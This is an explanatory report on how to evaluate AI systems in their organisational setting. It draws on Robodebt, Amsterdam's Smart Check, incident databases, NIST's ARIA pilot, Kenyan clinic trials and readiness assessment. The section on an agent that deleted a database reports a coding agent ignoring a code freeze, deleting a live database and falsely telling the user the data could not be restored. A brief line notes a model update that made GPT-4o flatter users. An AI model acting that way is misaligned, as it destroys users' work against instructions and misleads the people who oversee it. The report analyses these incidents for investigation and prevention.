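Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people with much simpler software. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to find and reclaim supposed overpayments of benefits. A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

Benefits depended on a claimant's income each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax records that covered longer periods, often a full year. If those records did not match what a claimant had declared, and the claimant did not supply payslips or other proof, the software spread the recorded income evenly over the period. It then treated the average as what the claimant had earned each fortnight.

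Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half while correctly reporting no income. Averaging their earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The claimant then appears to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the government demands repayment.

Robodebt's software did this arithmetic correctly, so a test against its specification would have found no fault. The failure lay in what officials treated as evidence of a debt and in who had to disprove it. Compliance staff had previously investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt left much of that work to claimants, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier.

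The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had advised against this use of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, because it did not fit the law. The proposal went ahead without the legislation it needed. When tribunals later ruled against individual debts, the department did not appeal, so those rulings set no precedent and the public heard little about them. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The court later put the total of such debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

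Better software would only have issued Robodebt's unlawful demands more efficiently. Robodebt is therefore stronger evidence for assessing organisations than Tempe, where the software had faults. Many assessments designed for AI would also not cover a system like Robodebt. The EU AI Act, for example, would probably not apply to software that only divides a sum by 26.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

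Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud, in a scandal in which an algorithm played a leading role and over which the government resigned. Officials in Amsterdam still wanted software to help them choose which welfare applications to investigate, and they spent about five years and hundreds of thousands of euros trying to make it fair. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports followed with the city's cooperation.

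The system, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of data on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city hired consultants, spoke to academics, and chose a model whose results staff could explain. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city adjusted the model. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes further precautions, including privacy and human rights impact assessments. One employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

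From April to July 2023, the city tried Smart Check on real applications. The model was biased and no more effective than caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) mentions a bias against women among those that remained. The city gave up the project. (The register gives September 2023 as the end date, while Lighthouse Reports puts the decision to shelve it in the autumn of 2024.)

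The pilot is direct evidence that the model failed. The model was meant to choose applications better than staff did, but it did not. It had been adjusted to remove bias in earlier tests, yet it still did not treat new applicants equally, as one would expect from the portability trap even within a single city.

The organisation did better. It ran a limited trial, kept people in charge of the decisions, measured the results and stopped. Some applicants may have faced needless investigations during those months, but the city never put a biased model into general use. But in its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025 and marked "out of use", the city still claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot found the opposite, so the entry would mislead an official in another city who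 relied on it.

A council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project when the city consulted them on the design. If the objection is that a city shouldn't use an algorithm to single out poor people as possible fraudsters, no pilot could answer it, even with a more accurate and less biased model. Lighthouse Reports found that participants and experts drew conflicting lessons along these lines. The pilot does not show that the purpose was wrong, but the city could have debated the purpose before it paid for a model.

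### The Minab school strike

In other cases, too little information is public to divide responsibility in this way. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Palantir's Maven system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

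According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These statements could all be true, because software can work as designed on old data while its users trust the result too much. An investigator would need to know how old the information on the school was, what the system displayed, who gave the warnings, and how long anyone spent reviewing the target. Until those facts are known, the strike remains unexplained and is not yet evidence about any particular way of assessing AI.

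### An agent that deleted a database

People directly involved in incidents with AI agents sometimes give their own accounts. For example, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, both described online an incident that occurred in July 2025 while Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent.

Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

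Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without acting. The incident could happen only because the agent disregarded an instruction and the product gave it access to live data. Replit could remove that access for every customer at once, but nobody could guarantee that the agent would always obey.

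These were quick public statements by the two parties, and they leave open why the agent ignored the freeze. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to find out. They divide possible causes into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
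- *Contextual factors* come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, misleading information or access to more tools than the task requires.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

In Lemkin's case, the agent's access to live data looks like a contextual factor, and its disregard of the freeze looks like a cognitive error. To test that, an investigator would want the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it could use. Public incident databases rarely contain these records, because reporting is voluntary and the material may be sensitive. An explanation the agent gives in a chat afterwards is much weaker evidence than a log.

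Even complete access to records may not reveal what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. The company had all its own training records, but it could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination.

Ezell and colleagues modelled their approach partly on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An investigator applying the last two would ask why Replit had released an agent that could reach live data, and whether any employee had warned against it. Ezell and colleagues' framework for agents has no separate level for supervisory or organisational causes.

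### What the databases can and cannot classify

Full investigations are rare, so researchers also look for patterns in large collections of incidents. They use the AI Incident Database most often. Anyone can submit an incident with supporting sources, mainly news reports, and editors review it. By November 2025 it contained 1,256 incidents and 6,163 reports.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used news reports to study AI failures at work. The researchers asked 202 workers what an AI system should be like for tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. A language model then read the news reports and judged which traits the AI had shown, and whether each incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait.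 By this method, 179 of 214 workplace incidents (83.6%) resulted from AI with traits that workers did not want.

The study's list of possible causes included only traits of the AI, so its method could not have found any other kind. In one incident, software at Amazon's Flex delivery service dismissed drivers based mainly on punctuality, even when traffic or weather had delayed them. The researchers attribute this to the AI being fast and definitive when personnel staff wanted it to be explainable and open to challenge. But Amazon had also chosen to let software dismiss people with very little human involvement. The researchers did not ask whether careful human review of each dismissal would have prevented the wrongful ones, and often it would have. They acknowledge that factors outside their framework may have contributed.

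They also attribute about 74% of the mismatches to developers, on weaker evidence, though their counts (293 of 378) come to 78%. They surveyed 197 developers and held developers potentially responsible wherever respondents preferred the trait that had caused the problem. The respondents had not built the systems in the incidents, and the survey could not show whether a developer or a manager had made the decision.

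Engineers' own records similarly leave out organisational factors. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components and sorted them into five technical categories by where the failure began. In one incident, a program repeated a failed request all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges. They class this as a failure of orchestration, the part of the system that coordinates the others. The scheme doesn't record whether anyone was on call that weekend. Paul and Nandy explicitly list insufficient staffing, missing emergency instructions and poor communication as outside their scope.

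*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) includes a category for operational failures, such as an alert that reaches the wrong team, but none of the 36 real incidents in its collection fell into it. The category's only examples are six composites that Bajaj created from anonymised company experience. The lack of real incidents does not reliably show that operational failures are rare, because court papers and news reports describe the output that hurt someone and would seldom mention a misdirected alert.

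The choice of classification scheme can also change the apparent cause of a single event. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj counts this as a compliance failure, because nobody checked the citations before the lawyer used them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute incidents of this type to AI that was too imaginative. Both explanations are correct, but the first is a reason to add a checking procedure and the second is a reason to use a different model.

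Users of these records notice gaps in them. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches new products with relevant past incidents. The tool's original eight features included the type of technology, the industry and the intended users, but not staffing or supervision. After 21 people tried it, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups.

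Uber's decision to remove the second operator shows how much depends on the categories. A coder who knew all about it would have had these options:

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the decision would go |
|---|---|---|
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | 12 pairs of AI traits | Nowhere |
| Paul and Nandy | Five technical categories | Nowhere |
| Tang and colleagues, original version | Eight product features | Nowhere |
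| Bajaj | Six classes of failure, one of them operational | Operational, if the coder thought it the main failure |
| Ezell and colleagues | System, contextual and cognitive factors | Perhaps contextual |
| HFACS | Acts, preconditions, supervision and organisation | Organisational influences |

Records of what happened after an incident reveal more about the organisations involved. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three incident databases and classified the responses reported in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. These categories made up between 37% and 42% of all labels, depending on the database.

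However, each entry is based on one media article, and a promise to act counts as a response. The researchers did not check whether anyone kept the promises or whether the promised actions worked. An article from the week of the Tempe crash could have reported that Uber had suspended its tests, but not that it later restored the second operator.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Bajaj also found that in 19 of the 36 real incidents (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual check or a complaint. Similarly, in 51% of the incidents Paul and Nandy studied, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every automatic health check. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job changed how a system indexed its documents, and the system gave fluent answers based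 on irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained.

Five of the 19 silent cases behind the 53% figure are failures of the monitoring or evaluation itself, which Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second engineer independently sorted 20 of the incidents into the same categories as Bajaj, but was not asked to judge which ones were silent. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share of silent incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

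Bajaj took the cases from court documents, regulatory filings, company accounts, academic papers and the press. Severe cases are more likely to appear in these sources, so the sample is not random. One case is the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from 1999 whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. It is an example of an organisation trusting a computer too much, but most people would not call it AI.

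Such a collection also cannot include failures that nobody discovered. If people eventually noticed every failure that set off an alarm but only half of the silent ones, the 19 silent cases would represent 38, and the true share of silent failures would be 38 of 55, or 69%. But crashes from which a system recovers within minutes rarely lead to court cases, so the records also omit many failures that did set off an alarm, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

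The benefits office would still be unwise to rely on alarms, because its software runs normally even when it wrongly freezes a payment. The claimant is probably the first to know that something has gone wrong.

### News coverage and the missing comparison

Journalists' interests shape what enters these databases. Incidents involving a death, a famous company or an absurd chatbot reply are likely to be recorded, but a claimant who goes three months without income and then gives up may never appear. Journalists' interests also make trends hard to interpret. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that imaginative AI caused a growing share of workplace incidents after 2022, when generative AI spread. Part of the growth could reflect wider use or greater press interest. If the use of a tool rises tenfold while reported incidents rise fivefold, the rate of reported incidents per use halves.

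A larger problem, which the databases share with the six patterns of Kroll and colleagues, is that neither includes uneventful deployments for comparison. Suppose a database showed that 80 of 100 incidents followed a rushed launch. If 80 of 100 uneventful deployments were also rushed, the figure would be no evidence that rushing is dangerous. If only 40 were rushed, the odds of a rushed launch would be six times as high among the incidents, and managers would have reason to take notice.

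The finding that 83.6% of workplace incidents involved unwanted traits is hard to interpret, because the survey measured which traits workers wanted in AI but not how often their ordinary tools lacked them. Most workers prefer precise AI to basic AI, for example, but many may use basic AI every day without any incident.

Detailed investigations can show how a decision led to a death, but on their own they also cannot show how much a particular lapse matters. The NTSB could show that the operator's phone use went unnoticed because Uber had no second operator in the car and nobody was watching the video. A count of news reports could not have shown this. But the NTSB also cited Uber's patchy enforcement of its drug-testing policy as a sign of poor safety culture, even though it found that the operator was not impaired. Investigators who search a busy company after a death will nearly always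 find some neglected policy. To learn how much that neglect matters, they would have to search companies that had no crash just as thoroughly.

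## How can an organisation decide what to measure in its own setting?

Investigators arrive after the harm and depend on whatever the organisation recorded. An organisation that is still planning a deployment can choose its measurements in advance, but some concerns are hard to measure. For example, managers in the benefits office may worry that caseworkers trust the fraud score too much, and logs don't record trust directly.

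In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe *context specification*, a way to turn such worries into things that people can observe. They want organisations to do this before picking any test or metric. Otherwise, they warn, evaluators may credit or blame the model for results that came from workloads and incentives. Evaluators may also settle on a convenient number that drifts away from what it should represent, much as the American health algorithm used cost to represent need.

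### From concerns to indicators

A *construct* is an idea that people cannot observe directly, so they measure it through signs called *indicators*. For example, reading ability is a construct, and answers on a reading test are indicators of it. In a deployment, the constructs might include fairness or over-reliance.

A *linking mechanism* is an explanation of how a system's behaviour and the way people use it could together lead to a particular result. Suppose a hiring tool lists applicants from best to worst. A busy recruiter reads from the top and stops once the shortlist is full, so a good applicant near the bottom misses out even though nobody rejected her. The model's accuracy score doesn't measure how far down the list the recruiter reads.

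The team doing the work first gathers its inputs. It needs to know who will approve, use and oversee the system, whom the system may affect, and what it is for, including other uses that people might foreseeably find for it. The team also collects the organisation's constraints and norms, its documents and logs, and any relevant laws. Three activities follow:

- In *elicitation*, the team asks people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops or surveys, and reads the documents.
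- In *systematisation*, it groups and filters the answers, then defines each remaining concern as a construct, in words that a recruiter and an engineer would understand in the same way.
- In *preliminary operationalisation*, it works out plausible linking mechanisms and proposes indicators for each construct.

The team writes up the results in a *Context Brief*, which describes the people involved, the workflow, the points where someone makes a decision, and what remains uncertain. The brief also maps each concern to a construct and each construct to possible indicators. For each question, the team notes whether evaluators can answer it *in silico*, by running tests on a computer, or only *in situ*, by observing the system where people use it. Evaluators choose the final metrics later.

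### The rail operator

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented company, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that recruits Rail Operations Controllers in 20 regions. The jobs are critical to safety, and recruiters have many applications and little time. The company wants to use a tool that ranks applicants and a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about each candidate.

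People's concerns lead to four constructs: productivity, over-reliance, accountability, and fairness and equity. Over-reliance began as the question "Are employees over-relying on the tool and losing critical skills?" According to the sample Context Brief, recruiters may accept, override or escalate a ranking, and they consult the chatbot about borderline or surprising candidates. They are also starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default.

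The brief suggests several linking mechanisms. Time pressure may lead recruiters to accept the ranking, and the chatbot's summary may fix their view of a candidate. The tool may also select for something other than skill at managing disruption, which a controller needs. Holmes and colleagues then list what the company would have to find out, such as how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the summary or the application first. They do not take the example as far as finished indicators, but the company could continue like this:

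| Question | Type of evidence | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking reward skill at managing disruption? | Outputs | Rank invented applications that differ only in that skill |
| Do the chatbot's summaries leave out important facts? | Outputs | Compare summaries with the full applications |
| How often do recruiters override the ranking, and do they move people up or down? | Use | Check the tool's logs, if they record overrides |
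| Do recruiters read the summary before the application? | Use | Watch them work, or log what they open |
| Do recruiters notice when the ranking is wrong? | Use | Have a second panel judge a sample without seeing the ranking |
| Are recruiters losing skill? | Use, over time | Have them judge applications without the tool, before launch and a year later |

The company could answer the first two questions before any recruiter used the tool. Good answers would not rule out over-reliance, because recruiters might still accept the few bad rankings the tool produced. Holmes and colleagues likewise argue that tests on a computer are not enough if the suspected mechanism involves pressure in the workflow.

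An override rate doesn't measure how many of the tool's errors recruiters catch. Suppose the tool ranks 1,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. One group of recruiters overrides 80 of the wrong rankings and 20 of the right ones, while another overrides 10 wrong rankings and 90 right ones. Both groups have an override rate of 10%, but the first catches 80% of the errors and the second catches 10%. The company therefore needs the second panel to judge a fairly large sample of rankings. If the panel judged 100 rankings and found ten errors, of which recruiters had caught five, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

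The original question also raised two worries, and the label "over-reliance" does not cover the second, that recruiters might lose skill. The evidence requested in the sample brief would not show whether this was happening. To find out, the company would have to test recruiters before launch, because it could not obtain that measurement a year later.

An organisation must also decide how much over-reliance is too much. Singapore AISI recommends naming the failures that would be unacceptable however rarely they occurred, and judging the others against an earlier version of the system, similar systems or human performance. For the rail company, the most useful comparison is probably with how its own recruiters performed without the tool, which again means collecting data before introducing it.

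### Testing with people in NIST's ARIA pilot

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage process that begins with context specification. Evaluators then design a study, run it, analyse the data, report to decision-makers, and monitor the system in use. In the paper's example, a school worries that teachers will rely too much on a chatbot. One indicator is how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against what pupils are supposed to learn.

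They acknowledge that this takes much more time, money and expertise than running test scripts, and may be more than a single team can manage. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes shared facilities for large trials, run by a forum called FRAME at Virginia State University. Both the six-stage process and context specification were developed through work for FRAME, so their authors have some stake in the demand for such trials.

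NIST has piloted a simpler form of testing with people in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. These were chatbots for discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning travel. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing: model testing, red-teaming and field testing. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its developer claims, and field testing investigates how people use it in ordinary ways.

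For the meal planner, the model test used a fixed series of requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and a patient with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to make the application suggest forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diets or preferences, then filled in a questionnaire. Experts also read and labelled the dialogues, which numbered 508 across the pilot.

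NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, each on a different task. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable:

| Level | Travel planner | TV series | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

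NIST warns against comparing the columns, because the applications and tasks differ. Within each column, the results also differ between levels of testing. The travel planner and the TV application looked better in the scripted test than with people, while the meal planner looked much worse. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, the application may handle scripted requests poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The paper also notes that the high model-testing scores came from small samples.

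The overall score is the highest of the three. That suits a cautious evaluator, but an average would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30. The field score also depends on who judges. The meal planner scored 2.03 based on field testers' own answers and 3.56 based on experts' labels for field dialogues. The TV application scored 5.00 from the testers and 3.58 from the experts. The analysis drew on only 19 field testers and had no measure of uncertainty, so these gaps may partly be noise.

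ARIA's field tests also do not fully reproduce the conditions of a workplace. An earlier version of NIST's plan says they take place in "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers had no manager, no queue of cases and no colleagues to copy, so the rail company could not learn from such a test whether its recruiters would skip applications on a busy day. NIST matched its questions to the construct of validity only after the testing was over. Under context specification, the matching would come first, and NIST says it may work in that order in future. In *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, an official told GovCIO Media & Research that later rounds will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to take.

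### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an LLM with its own staff and patients. The LLM is built into the patient record system and comments on clinicians' notes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma.

LLMs do very well on written cases from Kenyan primary care. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave 507 of these cases to five LLMs and to Kenyan doctors in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated the LLMs higher than the doctors on 9 of 11 criteria. For agreement with medical guidelines, the LLMs averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5, and the doctors averaged 2.86.

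The results with patients were less clear. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without Penda's tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the group without it. The tool may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients, or caused up to one more per 1,000.

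The notes did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. A manager who measured only the quality of notes would have reported a success, even though patients' recovery showed no clear difference. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

How clinicians used the advice may be part of the explanation. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They considered its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195 and partly in 573.

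*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool in the same clinics. The tool's outputs were impressive overall, with 99% of responses agreeing with local guidelines, although 115 contained a potentially harmful recommendation. The results were less impressive in use. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the records, yet 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations reached the final notes, at least in part. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result. Testing the outputs alone could not have shown which recommendations clinicians ignored and which they let through.

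The written cases and the trial are only partly comparable. The written cases were given to different models, and to doctors who mostly had less than a year's experience. They also compared an LLM with a doctor, while the trial compared clinicians with and without an LLM. But a clinic that bought the tool because of the written cases would probably have expected more benefit than the trial found.

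The choice of judge can change the result of an evaluation. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from an LLM. Academic doctors who later read the notes, without knowing which plan was which, preferred the revised plans, but on-site doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the on-site doctor's. They liked the tool, so a satisfaction survey would also have been favourable.

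These two trials cover one field and used models that are now out of date. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 28 documented deployments in education, health care and software engineering. Systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful, but these deployments were not a random sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating any single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task, users and setting. The rail company would therefore need its own trial. It could introduce the tool in ten of its regions first and compare them with the other ten, although with so few regions it would detect only large differences.

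### Weak points in the method

Neither trial tested context specification itself, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions. Holmes and colleagues say that their invented company cannot reproduce the politics and history of a real one, and they call for studies under real limits of time, staff and money. One useful study would be to give some organisations a Context Brief, let others plan their evaluations as usual, and count the problems each group found before launch.

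The method also depends on accurate internal records. Holmes and colleagues assume that an organisation has usable policies, process maps and incident logs, and they cite reviews which found that AI documentation is often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. The rail company's written procedure may require recruiters to read every application. If they stop halfway down the list on busy days, an LLM summary of the procedure will still say that they read every application.

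Holmes and colleagues would accept an LLM in place of interviews when an organisation has little access to its staff, but they say that informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure usually emerge only through direct contact. This is a problem because an organisation too busy to interview its recruiters is probably one where they take shortcuts. Staff may also hide a shortcut from a manager who could discipline them for it, so someone outside their chain of command should probably ask. If the company tracked overrides by name, recruiters might likewise override a few rankings just to look diligent. Schwartz and colleagues recommend that monitoring not become continuous surveillance of individuals.

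The people who choose the constructs influence what the assessment finds. Holmes and colleagues want the process to include people the criteria could disadvantage, but the team in their example interviews recruitment staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and no applicants. The sample brief doesn't list applicants as stakeholders either, although an earlier step identifies them as an affected group. An applicant might have asked whether a person would review a low ranking. None of the four constructs clearly covers that, so the company could get good results on all of them without checking whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

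The benefits office faces the same choice. Its managers might pick productivity as the construct and measure it by counting signed files. If two reviewers skimmed all 120 files a day instead of properly checking 48, that count would rise by 150%, even if skimming led to more wrong freezes. Claimants would be more likely to ask the office to count the days they go without income.

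## How can one tell whether an organisation is ready for a particular system?

Once an organisation knows what it wants to measure, it still has to decide whether to launch the system, and how widely. A *readiness assessment* checks before rollout whether a given organisation can run a given system at a given scale. Legara and colleagues, who described the two stalled school projects, propose a method called *Institutional Alignment Readiness* (IAR). It assesses only the organisation receiving the system, and they intend it to complement tests of the model.

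### Five conditions for a rollout

Legara and colleagues looked across their two projects and asked which missing conditions would rule out a responsible deployment even if the model worked. They arrived at five dimensions, with signs that an assessor can look for and a typical failure in each:

| Dimension | Signs to look for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational fit | A documented approval route, someone with authority to say go, pilot or stop, trained operators, and timing that suits the service calendar | The system works, but approvals are missing or the launch window passes |
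| Data | Data that represent the people served, agreed access and sharing, staff to label the data, and rules on deletion | The model looks promising, but data on the target population are missing or arrive too slowly |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers who can overrule the system, somewhere to refer people, protection from stigma, and stable staffing | Review exists only in name, or harmful output reaches people before anyone qualified steps in |
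| Funding | A budget beyond the pilot, a plan for maintenance and retraining, and continuity when leaders or funders change | The system works in the pilot, but nobody can maintain it once the first money runs out |
| Legal footing | A legal basis for collecting and sharing data, consent, ethics review where it applies, and a route to redress | Unresolved questions about consent or data use delay, narrow or suspend the rollout |

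An assessor could ask the benefits office for evidence of most items on the list, such as next year's budget or the reviewers' rota. But the list does not specify how much is enough. Two or five people would both count as "qualified reviewers", so the assessor would still have to work out how many files the reviewers can check.

Legara and colleagues left out public trust and political will because a project team can't readily assess or change them before a launch. This keeps the exercise practical, but it gives little weight to public opposition. Given its precautions, Amsterdam's Smart Check might have scored fairly well on several dimensions, and welfare recipients' objections to its purpose would have had little effect on the result.

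### Stages in place of a score

Finally, the assessors place the system at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. The stage depends on how each gap affects deployment. Some gaps, such as having no legal basis for sharing the data, block it altogether. Others limit its scope. For example, an institution that can train only a few operators might still run a pilot with tighter safeguards. The remaining gaps only need monitoring during the rollout.

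The benefits office's two reviewers can properly check only two fifths of the daily flags, so the office isn't ready for a full launch. It could be ready for a pilot covering two fifths of its claims.

Legara and colleagues give no total score, because two cases were too few to work out how to weight the dimensions or where to set a pass mark. A total could also hide a serious gap. Suppose assessors marked each dimension out of five, and one office got full marks for everything except human oversight, where it got 1. It would total 21, while an office that got 4 on every dimension would total 20, even though the first office had almost nobody to check the flags.

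They are less clear about whether strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. They call each dimension "independently necessary", which implies that it can't, but they also say the cases do not justify a rule on this. Perhaps the most sensible reading is that a full rollout needs all five, while a small pilot can proceed with gaps in some.

One dimension can also depend on another. For the photographic tool, the team had to settle the legal basis and approvals for sharing health-related data before it could collect data from a representative range of schools. For the speech tool, rules on consent, ethics and data retention determined which staff could see a child's risk score, and so who could refer the child for help. These tasks cannot all run in parallel. If legal approval takes three months, data collection four and reviewer training two, the project takes nine months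 in sequence, but would take four if the tasks could overlap completely. It makes sense to start with the legal questions.

Legara and colleagues recommend that technical staff, compliance experts, frontline operators and an external reviewer assess readiness together before anyone authorises a pilot, and again at every later stage. Otherwise, a manager who has promised a launch date would be judging readiness despite having an interest in going ahead.

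### What older readiness tools examine

Organisations already use several tools with similar names, but these examine different things:

| Tool | What it examines | A question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| AI maturity model | An organisation's general ability to adopt AI | Does the city have the skills and strategy to use AI at all? |
| Technology readiness levels | How far a technology has developed | Has the fraud software worked outside the laboratory? |
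| Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) | The conditions that help or hinder people in adopting a new practice | What would make caseworkers use the score well, badly or not at all? |
| IAR | One institution's ability to run one AI system at one scope | Can this office run this score on all its claims from April? |

A maturity model can help a ministry plan its budget and hiring. But Legara and colleagues point out that a ministry may be "AI ready" in general and still lack the referral routes or operator training that a particular system needs. Technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale developed by NASA, rate the technology but not the organisation that will use it. A tool could reach the top of the scale in one school system and then be introduced in another that has no specialists.

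CFIR, which health researchers use, is more similar to IAR. When Laura Damschroder and colleagues published it in 2009, they made the characteristics of the particular intervention one of its five domains, so an evaluator could apply it to one AI tool in one hospital. Legara and colleagues therefore understate its scope when they describe it as a tool for assessing general organisational readiness. IAR mostly adds a decision about the next stage and prompts specific to machine learning, such as those about representative data and money for retraining.

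### Two tools for Philippine schools

Legara and colleagues do not name the school system in their cases, but all three work at the Education Center for AI Research, part of the Philippine Department of Education. Legara is the center's managing director, according to the Daily Tribune's *DepEd unveils AI suite to modernize school management* (2026).

The team behind the photographic tool spent more than six months getting access to more schools, and about a dozen had used the tool by the time of the paper. A wider rollout depended on whether new data covered enough kinds of school, whether staff could refer the children it flagged, and whether different units could lawfully share pupils' health-related data. The school calendar also limited when the team could collect data and act on its decisions.

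The speech tool grew out of a different project, which the team gave up because it could not get the data. Officials had helped to define the new problem, but the team still needed a lot of coordination to turn what they wanted into something the institution could govern. Internal reviewers then set conditions for going beyond a limited pilot:

- restrictions on who could see a child's risk score
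- a comparison with existing screening practice
- protection against stigmatising labels
- formal referral routes
- ethics and consent requirements, and limits on keeping data
- monitoring, and a plan for changes of leadership

Legara and colleagues conclude that both projects stalled for institutional reasons and not technical ones. The division isn't quite so clean. Training data from too narrow a range of settings are a weakness in the model, whatever caused it, and a good datasheet would record them. Comparing the speech tool with existing screening is also a test of the tool. But no test of either model could have revealed that access to more schools would take half a year, or whether a specialist would be available. (Their claim that a NIST assessment would also have missed such gaps is too strong, since NIST's framework does address deployers.)

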